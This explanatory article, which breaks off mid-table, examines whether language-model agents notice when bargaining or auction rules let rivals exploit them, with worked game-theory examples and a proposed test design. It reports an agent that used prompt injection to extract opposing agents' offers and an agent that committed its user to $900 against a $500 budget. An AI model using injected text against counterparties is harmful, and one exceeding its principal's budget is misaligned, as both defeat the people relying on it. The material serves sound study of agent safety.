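# Can AI agents detect when an interaction protocol lets others exploit them?

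## What an interaction protocol is and how it can be exploited

An interaction protocol is the set of rules for who may send what in an exchange, in what order, who sees it, and how the outcome is decided. Auctions and chess games both have one. Software agents that run on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) now buy, sell and bargain for people and companies. Sometimes a designer has chosen the rules carefully, and sometimes the agents work under whatever rules the chat software imposes. If the rules favour one side, the other can lose money even when everyone follows them.

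Suppose two retailers want the same pallet of surplus laptops, and each sends a purchasing agent. The seller will take the higher offer, and the winner pays what it offered. To keep the contest fair, the agents agree in a shared chat to post their offers "simultaneously". But one message arrives first, and a language model writes its reply from all the text in its input, which for the slower agent includes the faster agent's offer. Even if it had not planned to cheat, the slower agent can answer a $4,000 offer with $4,001, or stay out if the laptops are worth less than that to its retailer.

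Posting its offer first in the chat can halve an agent's average gain. Suppose each agent knows what the pallet is worth to its own retailer, but knows only that the rival's figure is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000. If the offers are sealed, game theory's standard solution is for each agent to offer half its own figure. An agent whose retailer values the pallet at $8,000 then offers $4,000 and wins whenever the rival's figure is below $8,000, which is four times in five. It gains $4,000 each time it wins, so $3,200 on average. If the agent instead posts the same $4,000 offer first in the chat, the rival tops it whenever the pallet is worth more than $4,000 to the rival's retailer. The agent then wins only two times in five, and its average gain falls to $1,600. No other opening offer would do better, because an offer of b dollars gains (8,000 − b) × b/10,000 on average,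 which is highest when b is 4,000.

If the retailer of the agent that writes last also values the pallet at $8,000, that agent can top any opening offer, since none exceeds $5,000. It pays $2,500 on average and gains $5,500, compared with $3,200 under sealed offers. The extra $2,300 is its last-mover advantage, the gain from choosing after seeing what the others have chosen. The seller also loses, because the average winning price drops from $3,333 to $2,500.

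Whether a game is simultaneous depends on its information order, the order in which the parties learn each other's choices, rather than on when they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but the game still counts as simultaneous as long as neither knows the other's plan when it chooses. The laptop agents were meant to choose without knowing each other's choices, but the chat gave them a different information order. This mismatch is an order flaw, a feature of a protocol that gives one party information, or a choice, that it would not have in the intended game.

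Software can make an exchange of messages effectively simultaneous even if it handles them one at a time. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play repeated games with a short exchange of messages before each move. Their program called the models one after the other but showed neither message until both were written. They call this "simultaneous in information". The laptop chat has no way to hold back an early message. A trusted go-between could do this, and so could a commitment scheme, the cryptographic equivalent of a sealed envelope.

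### Basic terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Australia's industry department, uses "agent" to mean a language model together with software that lets it plan a step, take it, observe the result and repeat. This loop lets the agent negotiate over several rounds and close a deal before any person has read the exchange. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a party. Game theorists measure payoffs as "utility", a ranking of outcomes on some scale, but money is a good enough measure in most commercial cases. The payoff that matters is the principal's; when the faster laptop agent gives away half its expected gain, for example, the retailer bears the loss.

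Engineers also use the word "protocol" for the format of messages between machines. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) instead assumed that machines could exchange and understand messages, and asked how they would reach agreements. They warned that if the rules for reaching agreements were primitive, the machines would make wrong decisions and the people who depended on those decisions would suffer. People still confuse the message format with the rules, even though two agents can exchange perfectly formatted, authenticated messages under rules that ruin one of them. A protocol also differs from a strategy, which is how an agent, or whoever instructs it, chooses among the moves the protocol allows. The protocol sets which moves are legal and what follows from them.

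A statement is cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and does not bind the speaker. "My final price is $90" is cheap talk if the speaker can say $85 a minute later. A commitment takes away the freedom to change course, such as a deposit the buyer forfeits by backing out or a signed order the seller can enforce. The laptop agents' agreement to post at the same moment was cheap talk because nothing in the chat held either agent to it, and the one that happened to write last lost nothing by ignoring it.

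### Where a loss comes from

An agent can get a bad deal even when the rules are sound. It may have negotiated badly, or somebody may have attacked the model itself, for instance with instructions hidden in a message. Bad rules, bad negotiating and attacks on the model all came up in one small prototype, built by members of the MACH Alliance, a software industry group. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (MACH Alliance, 2026) describes the prototype, in which a fictional retailer was 100 tents short and its buying agent could pay up to $94 a unit. The agent negotiated with three verified suppliers at once, in separate conversations.

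Without one piece of code, the buyer in those three conversations gave the order to whichever supplier answered first. No alert fired, because the deal was valid, the supplier was verified and the price was within company policy. Better negotiating in any one conversation would not have helped, because the missing rule governed when the buyer could accept an offer across all three. The builders fixed this by making the buyer wait for every supplier's final answer before accepting any offer. In their standard run, this let the buyer compare $91.68 per unit from one supplier with $92.24 from another, a difference of $56 on the order.

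The builders also found buyer agents bidding against themselves by countering with more than the supplier was asking. This was poor play, not a result of the protocol's rules, and the builders stopped it with a hard limit on counter-offers. They also treated the suppliers' prose as untrusted, because it is passed to a model and can contain hidden instructions.

Changing one thing at a time helps separate these causes. If the rules stay the same and the model changes, any change in the result comes from the player. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports such an experiment in retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. One agent had a budget of $500 for an iPhone and committed its user to $900. An agent that kept to its budget would have avoided that purchase under the same protocol. If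 a faultless player is in the losing position, any remaining loss comes from the rules. In the laptop chat, half the expected gain is still lost however well the faster agent bids.

An attacker can also target the model itself. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other about 180,000 times. One of the agents that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, text that a model mistakes for instructions it should obey. It got opposing agents to reveal what they were prepared to offer, and when they later proposed anything worse, it asked how it was supposed to do that. The bargaining rules gave it no right to that information, but they did allow free text. Accepting only numbers would have left the attacker much less room, a simple protection that designers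 may miss if they blame only the model.

Often an experiment cannot show whether a weak player or a flawed protocol is to blame. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received order proposals and paid. Every model they tested showed a strong bias towards the first proposal, which made speed of response worth 10 to 30 times as much as quality. A patient agent could have waited and compared proposals, which points to a weak player. But the market also delivered proposals one by one and let the customer's agent close at any moment, and a rule like the tent buyer's would have removed most of the advantage of responding quickly. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer in price, quality and brand, deals with this problem by first requiring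 a model to show that it does not just take whatever comes first, since otherwise its choices would not reveal its preferences.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Better models and stricter budgets help a weak player, and filters help against injected text, but none of these would keep the laptop offers sealed.

### Noticing, limiting and repairing

Coping with a bad protocol can mean noticing the flaw, limiting the loss or repairing the flaw, and an agent can have any one of these abilities without the next. An agent notices a flaw if it can tell that the rules give the other side something it wouldn't have in the intended game. It limits the loss if it ends up better off than an agent that carried on regardless, perhaps by refusing to write first or by walking away. It repairs the flaw if it proposes different rules that would remove the advantage.

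The laptop case shows why noticing a flaw in the protocol may not be enough. An agent that fully understands its position can't post a better figure than one that suspects nothing. Only a move outside the bidding can help it, and it may not have one if its principal has told it to make an offer by noon. Models also often recognise a situation and then fail to act on it. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents grasped the structure of the problem but fell back on rules of thumb, taking 2.98 rounds on average to agree where the theoretical solution needed 1.25. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents responded to what their counterpart valued but did not reliably turn it into trades that helped them. The final agreements followed the first proposed price far more closely than the agents' own priorities. Neither experiment involved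 a rigged protocol, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an agent may well mention a protocol's flaw in its reasoning and still play as if it had not noticed.

Safeguards can also protect an agent's principal when the agent doesn't recognise a bad deal. In the single-good bargaining of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal, although it knew its own value or cost. Eight attempts came when the agents had the least information, five when they had coarse information, and none when they had full information. Safeguards outside the model blocked all 13, and each blocked trade gave both sides zero.

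Such a floor catches only outright losses. The faster laptop agent never makes a loss. It gains $1,600 on average when it should have gained $3,200, so no safeguard that looks for negative gains would be triggered. The tent buyer's race was similar in that every price was within policy.

Repairing a protocol is harder still, because the new rules must close the gap, open no other, and be acceptable to the counterpart. The faster laptop agent could propose that its rival post first, but that would only transfer the advantage from the rival to itself. It could propose that both send their offers privately to the seller, but that works only if the seller doesn't reveal one offer to get a higher one. The tent buyer could fix its procedure alone because it alone decided when to say yes, but two rivals in a chat need each other's agreement, and the one that expects to write last has little reason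 to agree to a change. A platform operator can also impose sealed offers, even on agents that don't see the problem and would never have asked for them.

### Why the question became practical

Researchers have studied rules for bargaining machines since the 1990s, but until recently few machines bargained on anyone's behalf. In 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents from different makers, and a companion standard for payments. Bansal and colleagues say Google developed the payment standard with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. That December, agents for 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic traded real belongings without human sign-off, according to the company's *Project Deal* (2026). By July 2026 the trade press was treating the practice as established. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026)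 described agents that already negotiated supplier contracts and closed deals, and left it to companies to decide how much authority to give the software.

For their August 2026 analysis, Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that most agents facing outsiders had narrow tasks and strict guardrails. Purchasing is moving faster than these findings might suggest. Shao (19 November 2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that Amazon's shop for business software now lets a company give an agent a budget and decide which purchases still go to a person. This automates only the buying side. An executive at Vanta, a compliance firm that works with Amazon on the scheme, expects agents to take over more of the small, high-volume purchases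 entirely, while people stay involved in deals of seven figures and up. In those small purchases, a loss of a few dollars caused by the order of messages would be hard to spot.

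## How to find the flaw: who learns what, and when

A designer can look for an order flaw on paper, before any agent runs. The audit has four steps:

1. List every message in the exchange, including those the software sends by itself, such as receipts and timeouts.
2. Next to each message, note who can read it, from what moment, and what that reader can still change.
3. Draw the game that these notes describe, and beside it the game the designer intended.
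4. Calculate what each party can expect from good play in each game. The shortfall is that party's exploitability.

The table below shows the first two steps for the laptop agents. A is the agent whose offer arrives first, and B is its rival.

| Message | Intended reader | Who can read it, and when | What that reader can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's offer | The seller, once both offers are in | The seller and B, at once | B can still choose its own offer |
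| B's offer | The seller, once both offers are in | The seller and A, at once | A can do nothing, if each agent offers only once |
| The seller's decision | Both agents | Both agents, at once | Nothing |

The flaw is in the first row, where B reads A's offer before committing to its own. The second row is harmless only if each agent can make just one offer. If the chat accepts revised offers, the agents can keep responding to each other, and the sealed contest becomes an open auction where it matters who offers last.

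### Who can read a message

The third column should list everyone who could read a message, even if they aren't supposed to. Auction theory mostly assumes that the designer decides who sees what. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, some players may see others' moves before choosing, and the rules can't depend on who saw what because nobody can verify it. An outcome is called "leakage-proof" if no player uses leaked information. A designer can similarly check whether any party would act differently after seeing each message early, since a leak does no harm if it wouldn't change what anyone does.

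The seller and the platform operator belong in the column too, along with any reason they have to pass a message on. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel, 2026) studies this for Ethereum, a public blockchain on which firms bid to have their block of transactions added next. Some bidders are fast enough to react to a rival's bid. If only one bidder is this fast, the seller loses by showing it the other bids, because it will then bid only enough to win. If two or more are, they compete with each other after seeing the bids, and the seller gains from sharing them. A seller's unenforced promise of secrecy is therefore less reliable when several bidders are fast. But a seller that can bind itself in advance does best by sharing nothing.

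The notes must also describe the software as it actually runs. CodeHawks' *Lack of Commitment Scheme Enables Move Revelation and Cheating*, a reviewer's report on a blockchain game of rock-paper-scissors, warned that the second player could read the first player's move. It rated the problem severe, but the judge rejected it as an "incorrect statement". Running a trial with two dummy agents and logging everything each one receives helps avoid both false alarms and missed leaks.

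### Drawing the game and putting a number on it

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Each fork is a choice by one player, each branch is a possible move, and each end point lists the payoffs. An information set groups the forks that a player cannot tell apart when it has to choose. Even simultaneous moves go into the tree one after the other. In *NashDreamer* (2026), a system that learns to play games with hidden information, the second player's information set leaves out what the first player did. The intended laptop auction and the real one therefore have the same tree, but B can tell which of A's possible offers it is answering only in the real one.

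A program called Gambit computes solutions from such trees. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), Deng, Wang and Savani had language models translate plain-English rules into Gambit files. The models, now several generations old, struggled most with what each player could not see. When a separate first step dealt with that question alone, the best model got all 18 of the team's own test games right. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) describes a tool that automatically checks whether anyone gains by departing from a protocol, and whether honest parties stay safe if others do. But this tool also needs someone to supply the tree, and if the tree omits a leak, the tool's proof of safety will not apply to the real protocol.

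The formula for the last step is:

exploitability of a party = V(intended game) − V(actual game)

V is the average payoff the party can secure with its best play when the others see everything the game lets them see and make the best use of it. A positive result means the flaw costs the party money, and a negative one means the party profits.

Researchers more often use the word for a weakness in a strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as how much more than the game's normal value an opponent wins by responding perfectly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages the gain each player could make by switching to its best reply. Both definitions score the player under fixed rules, whereas the formula above scores the rules themselves. It assumes a faultless player, so poor bargaining can't make a sound protocol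 look rigged.

### Matching pennies: the exposed player loses everything

In matching pennies, A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins $1 from B if the choices match and loses $1 to B if they differ. If neither can see the other's choice, A can choose by tossing a coin, and A's average winnings will be $0 whatever B does. B can do the same, so the game is worth $0 to both.

If B sees A's choice first, B can always pick the opposite, and A loses $1 every time. A's exploitability is 0 − (−1) = $1, the whole stake. Choosing by coin toss no longer helps A, because B still sees the choice before responding.

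A can lose the same dollar without any leak if its choices are easy to guess. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six current models several versions of this game. In one version, which was strategically the same as the ordinary game, three commercial models playing A's role chose whichever option the prompt listed first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. An opponent that knew the order would have won almost every round.

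Foster then raised the prize for matching on one option to eight times the base prize. In theory, A should still choose that option half the time, but all six models chose it in at least 95% of their replies. With a base prize of $10, A would average $18.75 in equilibrium. An opponent that predicts A's choice can hold that average to about $10, even if the moves are sealed. A random-number tool helped the models follow probabilities set by somebody else, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose the probabilities themselves.

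### Battle of the Sexes: the exposed player gains

Moving last is not always better. Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, must settle on a file format for orders, either X or Y. If both pick X, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both pick Y, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If they pick different formats, neither gets anything. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

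If B sees A's choice, A picks X. B would have preferred Y, but once A has picked X, B gets 1 from X and nothing from Y, so B also picks X. A gets 2 because B could see its choice, so A wants B to know it, unlike in matching pennies, where A needs to hide its choice.

The simultaneous version has no single value to compare this with, because it has three stable outcomes. Both agents can pick X, both can pick Y, or each can pick its own favourite two times in three. In the third outcome, the formats match only four times in nine and each agent averages 2/3, which is also the most that either can guarantee itself. Measured against that guarantee, A's exploitability is 2/3 − 2 = −4/3 and B's is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so the leak helps both. But if the designer meant the agents to settle the format by a fair coin toss, each should have expected 1.5, and the leak leaves B half a point worse off. Nobody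 can say who lost until the designer writes down what the intended game was supposed to deliver.

### The first-price auction: noticing is not enough

Economists call the laptop contest a first-price auction, because the winner pays its own bid. The arithmetic is simpler if each agent's value is a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Multiplying the results by $10,000 converts them back to dollars.

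With sealed bids, if B bids half its value, a bid of b from A wins when B's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. If A's value is v, its average gain is therefore (v − b) × 2b. The numbers v − b and b always add up to v, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so A's best bid is v/2. The same reasoning applies to B, so the equilibrium is for each to bid half its value. A then wins with probability v and gains v/2 when it wins, for an average gain of v²/2. The average of v² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so before learning their values, A and B each expect to gain 1/6.

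If B can see A's bid b, B bids slightly more whenever its own value is higher than b, and otherwise lets A win. A then wins with probability b instead of 2b, so its average gain is (v − b) × b. A's best bid is still v/2, but A now gains v²/4 on average, or 1/12 averaged over all values of v.

If A bids b, B gains its value minus b when its value is higher than b, and nothing otherwise. Averaged over B's possible values, this gain is (1 − b)²/2. A's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so B's average gain is 7/24. The seller receives b whoever wins, so its average revenue is 1/4.

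| | Sealed bids | B sees A's bid | Exploitability | In laptop dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | $833 |
| B | 1/6 | 7/24 | −1/8 | −$1,250 |
| Seller | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | $833 |
| Total | 2/3 | 5/8 | 1/24 | $417 |

The last row is value that nobody receives. It disappears because B sometimes wins a pallet that is worth more to A's retailer.

The leak doesn't change A's best bid because it halves A's chance of winning at every bid A would consider, so the faster laptop agent could not bid better by noticing the leak. Walking away earns 0 and staying earns 1/12, so leaving helps only if A has a better deal elsewhere. Otherwise A can do better only by getting the rules changed.

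*Auctions with Leaks about Early Bids* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues) shows that the same holds for a wider family of value distributions, for some cautious bidders, and for leaks that occur only sometimes. If B sees the bid with probability p, A's expected gain is 1/6 − p/12. With other distributions, A should adjust its bid, though this may recover little of what it loses from the leak. Suppose low values are more common than high ones, as when each agent's value is the lower of two random draws. An agent with the top value of 1 would bid 0.33 in a sealed auction and should bid 0.42 if its rival sees the bid. The change raises its average gain from 0.370 to 0.385, compared with 0.667 in a sealed auction.

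Fischer and colleagues also tested the theory on students in a laboratory. When second bidders saw a bid they could profitably beat, they beat it in 619 of 633 cases. As the chance of a leak rose from zero to three quarters, first bidders' average earnings fell from 12.28 to 8.95 units and second bidders' rose from 13.13 to 20.59. First bidders knew the odds of a leak but hardly changed their bids, as the theory predicts.

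Leaks of this kind are common outside the laboratory. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate by Ivanov and Nesterov that leaks occurred in 16% of more than 600,000 Russian procurement auctions. Earlier work on the same market looked for bidders who bid last, close to the deadline, and won by a narrow margin. A platform operator can search its own logs for the same pattern.

A different price rule can remove most of the reason to look at a rival's bid. In a second-price auction the winner pays the loser's bid, so bidders normally do best by bidding their full value. Häfner and colleagues show that this format is leakage-proof. So is a well-designed Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it and only one bidder can act at each step.

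However, the protection in a second-price auction depends on how losers behave. If B sees that A's bid is above B's own value, B will lose, but its bid still sets the price A pays. Fischer and colleagues show that a spiteful B, which always bids just below A in this situation, brings the averages back to 1/12 for A and 7/24 for B, the same as in the leaky first-price auction. Here A does benefit from noticing the leak, because it earns 1/12 only if it cuts its bid to half its value, and it earns nothing if it keeps bidding its full value.

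### Deadlines

Many protocols set a closing time but leave the order of moves to the parties, so each may try to go last. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, by Roth and Ockenfels, compared 240 auctions on eBay with 240 on Amazon, which also ran auctions at the time. On both sites, bidders entered a maximum and the software bid for them, going only as high as needed. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

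Bids arrived in the last minute in 89 of the eBay auctions and in one of the Amazon auctions. eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early, but experienced bidders there tended to bid later than beginners. On Amazon, experienced bidders tended to bid earlier, if experience made any difference. A late bid on eBay left no time for a response from rivals who raised their bids whenever they were outbid. It also kept information private, since an antiques expert who bids early reveals to others that the piece is probably genuine. But late bidders risked missing the close, and 86% of those who answered a survey had at least once started a bid that didn't get in on time.

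Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, found in controlled experiments that the ending rule was enough to produce the gap, so any difference between eBay and Amazon users does not account for it. Language models respond to the rule in the same direction. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, bid in simulated eBay-style auctions. The winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, and in 2 of 30 with an extension rule.

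In an audit, a message that arrives too late to be answered counts as the last move. The designer should check whether the slowest agent has time to read and reply between the last permitted message and the close. If an agent takes 20 seconds to reply, it cannot answer an offer sent 5 seconds before the close.

Waiting can also protect the exposed party. Mazorra and colleagues point out that bidders who expect the seller to share their bids will hold them back until the last moment, effectively turning an open auction into a sealed one. This works only if the bidders are about equally fast. A bidder with a quicker connection can wait for the others' last-second bids and still bid before the auction closes.

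In bargaining, too, many deals come just before time runs out. An earlier version of the eBay study, *Last Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, likened the timing of final bids to this "deadline effect". The party with the right to make the last offer has the advantage. Suppose two agents, A and B, can gain $100 between them by reaching a deal, and B makes the final offer. A can then only accept or get nothing, so if A cares only about money, B can offer it $1 and keep $99. Since B knows this, it has no reason to settle for less earlier.

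B's position is weaker if delay shrinks the gain. If only $40 of the gain will be left by the final offer, B can expect almost $40 from waiting, so A can settle immediately by offering B $40 and keeping $60. The right to make the last offer is therefore worth about as much as the gain left at the end. If a coin toss decides who has that right, each agent can expect about half.

### Races to commit first

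An agent can also gain by committing irreversibly to a choice before the other agent chooses. In the file-format game, A did well because B could see A's choice and A could not take it back. If the rules let either agent commit at any time, each will hurry to do so first.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which B has a coin that it may hand to A, and A may then destroy them both. Without commitments, B keeps the coin because A would only hurt itself by carrying out a threat to destroy them, and the payoffs are 0 for A and 1 for B. But if A first deploys an unstoppable program that will destroy both unless A receives the coin, B hands it over, and the payoffs become 1 for A and 0 for B. If B had first committed to keeping the coin no matter what, the threat would have been useless to A. Such programs are practical on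 blockchains, where a "smart contract" runs automatically and others can read its code before they act.

The audit could also test whether commitments ever change the result, by letting the parties bind themselves in every possible order. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if commitments never change its result. A computer can check this quickly for two players who see every move, but in general the problem is intractable.

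The check can distinguish between protocols that look alike. Landis and Schwartzbach applied it to two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. One scheme passed, but the other failed because the seller could deploy a program that forced the buyer to dispute delivery of goods it had received, and the buyer lost its deposit.

An agent can make such threats less profitable by refusing some of the time. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one has committed itself to taking $6 or nothing. If the other accepts slightly less than five-sixths of the time, the demand earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. But this deters only a party that foresees the refusals. If the other party is a program already committed to its demand, each refusal costs the refuser $4.

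Making everyone commit at the same moment can make things worse, even though it may seem the obvious repair. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies exchanges in which an informed party advises another, who then decides. For instance, a shopkeeper knows whether a product is sound, and a customer decides whether to buy it. Before the advice, either party can commit to a payment, such as a refund if the product turns out to be defective or a tip if the advice proves good.

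If the adviser commits first, the two parties' combined payoff is always at least as high as under the best fixed decision (such as always buying or never buying), but the most valuable outcome may be impossible. If the decider commits first, the most valuable outcome is always possible, but in some games the result can also be worse than any that could arise without commitments. If both commit at the same time, they face that same risk, and in some games the most valuable outcome is also impossible.

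## How to test whether an agent notices

An audit shows a designer where an order flaw is, but not whether an agent working under those rules would notice it. As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test this directly. In the closest study, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two models bargain and bid, and measured how far the results fell short of the theoretical best. In their auction, where an agent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, one model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one. But they planted no flaw in the rules for the models to find.

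The evidence on whether agents notice exploitable protocols is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from studies of models searching program code for flaws or playing games with sound rules. A designer who needs to know whether a particular agent would notice has to test it, and can use these studies to help design the test.

### Pairs that differ in one rule

The test consists of pairs of protocols, one flawed and one sound, that differ in a single rule. For the laptop auction, the rule in the flawed version could be that the chat shows each offer as soon as it arrives, and in the sound version that the chat shows both offers once both have arrived. The two versions can share their software. The program that Lorè and colleagues used normally holds back the first message, and releasing it early would create the flawed version.

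A tester needs a sound version of the protocol as well as the flawed one to tell whether an agent recognises the flaw or distrusts every protocol. In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026), Rahman, Sakib and their co-authors tested models on programs that move assets between blockchains. They wrote one secure program and four variants, each with a planted flaw, and confirmed that each attack worked on the flawed variant and failed on the secure program. Most of the models flagged nearly every program, secure or not. Given a flawed program without comments, they identified the planted flaw only 24% of the time.

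When the researchers restored the programmers' original comments, some of which described the flaw, the figure rose to 60%. Hints can also cause false alarms. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of nearly identical blockchain programs and found that they relied on the names of variables and functions, which often led them to report flaws that weren't there. A test for order flaws should therefore avoid words like "leak" and "unfair", and it shouldn't ask the agent to look for problems. The agent should get its ordinary instruction, such as to buy the pallet as cheaply as it can.

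The agent also needs a choice that the flaw should change. The tester can't use its offer in the laptop auction, because the best offer is the same in both versions, but can let the agent skip the auction for another deal. Suppose the pallet is worth $8,000 to the agent's retailer, and the retailer would gain $2,400 from a deal with another supplier if the agent stays out of the auction. With sealed offers, the auction is worth $3,200 on average, so the agent should bid. If the rival sees its offer, the auction is worth only $1,600, so the agent should take the other deal.

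### What the agent says, does and proposes

Noticing a flaw, limiting the loss and repairing the rules are separate abilities, so the tester should score them separately.

To score what the agent says, the tester first lets it do its job and records any objection it raises unprompted. The tester then asks a fresh copy of the agent a neutral question about the same rules, such as what each agent will know about the other's offer when it makes its own. An objection should count only if it identifies the rule that causes the problem. Rahman and Sakib's team applied the same standard, so a model that flagged a different flaw got no credit for a diagnosis.

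The copy that answers the question shouldn't see what the first copy did, or it may simply justify that choice. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) used this separation in *Instrumenting Failure*, where three small models played games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. At each decision, the researchers asked for a move in one request and, in another that didn't include the move, asked what the model believed about the opponent's hidden state. They also withheld the belief scores of a model that gave the same move and the same belief whatever it saw. A tester should treat the agent's actions similarly, because an agent that walks away from every auction will be right in half of them whether or not it noticed the flaw.

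The tester can score a repair by putting the proposed rule into the protocol and recalculating each party's exploitability. A proposal that the rival should post first fails this check. For the sound version of the protocol, the best answer is to leave the rules unchanged.

### Seats, labels and familiar games

The agent should take both seats in every pair. In the laptop auction, the agent that posts first has a reason to object, while the agent that posts last profits from the flaw and may keep quiet about it. An agent that objects only when it posts first may still notice the flaw when it posts last, and the neutral question helps show whether it does.

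Results from one role in a game may not hold in the other. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) trained a small model to play hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies in which the seeker wins a round if the choices match. They then had it play against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Over 50 rounds with one point at stake in each, the small model gained 1.9 points on average as seeker and lost 14.7 as hider.

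A model can also judge a protocol without playing. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tests whether a model watching rock-paper-scissors can work out which strategies the players are using, so its score for understanding doesn't depend on winning. A tester could similarly show an agent the log of an auction in which it has no stake.

The names and order of the options also need to vary. Foster's models tended to pick whichever option came first in the prompt. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that their models preferred the option labelled A, wherever it stood in the list. The models often gave the best move a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but the probability was much lower when it was labelled B.

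A well-known game is a poor test, because a model may have memorised the answer. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) altered two famous games to see whether models would work out the new answer. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the paper's version, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 1. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting.

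The first alteration kept these payoffs but renamed the moves "stag" and "hare", after another game, the Stag Hunt. The second kept the original names but used the Stag Hunt's payoffs, so that each player got 6 if both cooperated and a lone defector got 4. Cooperating is then the best reply to a player who cooperates, and a model that has memorised "defect" will get it wrong. A third version changed both the names and the payoffs.

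The other game was rock-paper-scissors. In one version the researchers reversed which move beats which, in another they tripled the stakes when rock meets paper, and in a third they did both. Tripling the stakes changes the equilibrium from playing each move a third of the time to playing scissors three times in five, and rock and paper once in five each. Against a player who still plays each move equally often, an opponent who always plays paper wins two-thirds of a point per round on average.

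Six models from 2024 and 2025 played 16 rounds of each Prisoner's Dilemma variant and 24 of each rock-paper-scissors variant, usually five times, against copies of themselves and simple programs. Renaming the moves made little difference to the stronger models, but Mistral Large became slower to adapt and less consistent. Changing the payoffs caused more difficulty. With the Stag Hunt's payoffs, many models moved towards cooperation, some of them late, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often missed the higher payoff. Those two were also less cooperative in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where they scored about 31 to 49 points against copies of themselves, while three other models scored 64, so their caution may be a general habit rather than a memorised answer.

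With triple stakes in rock-paper-scissors, many models kept playing each move about a third of the time. Their total scores stayed near zero, as in the ordinary game, so the scores alone would not have revealed the mistake.

A tester can apply this idea to order flaws by changing who gains when an agent's choice is visible. In the file-format game, for example, the agent whose choice is visible does better. If that agent objects that its choice is exposed, it has probably recognised a familiar pattern without working out the payoffs.

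### Why false alarms count

An agent can catch every flaw by objecting to everything, or avoid all false alarms by never objecting. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can check claims about a location, avoids raw accuracy because a model that always answers "no" gets every false claim right, even if it can't tell false claims from true ones.

A better measure is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every protocol gives the agent some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the agent objects when the evidence passes a threshold. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of protocol, flawed or sound, with a higher average for flawed ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. If it is zero, the agent can't tell flawed protocols from sound ones.

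A tester can calculate d′ from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed protocols that the agent objects to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound ones. The formula is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The agent's threshold, or criterion, is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. The agent is reluctant to object when c is positive and objects readily when c is negative.

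Suppose two agents each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound protocols:

| | Objections to flawed protocols | Objections to sound protocols | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary agent | 80 | 60 | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | −0.55 |
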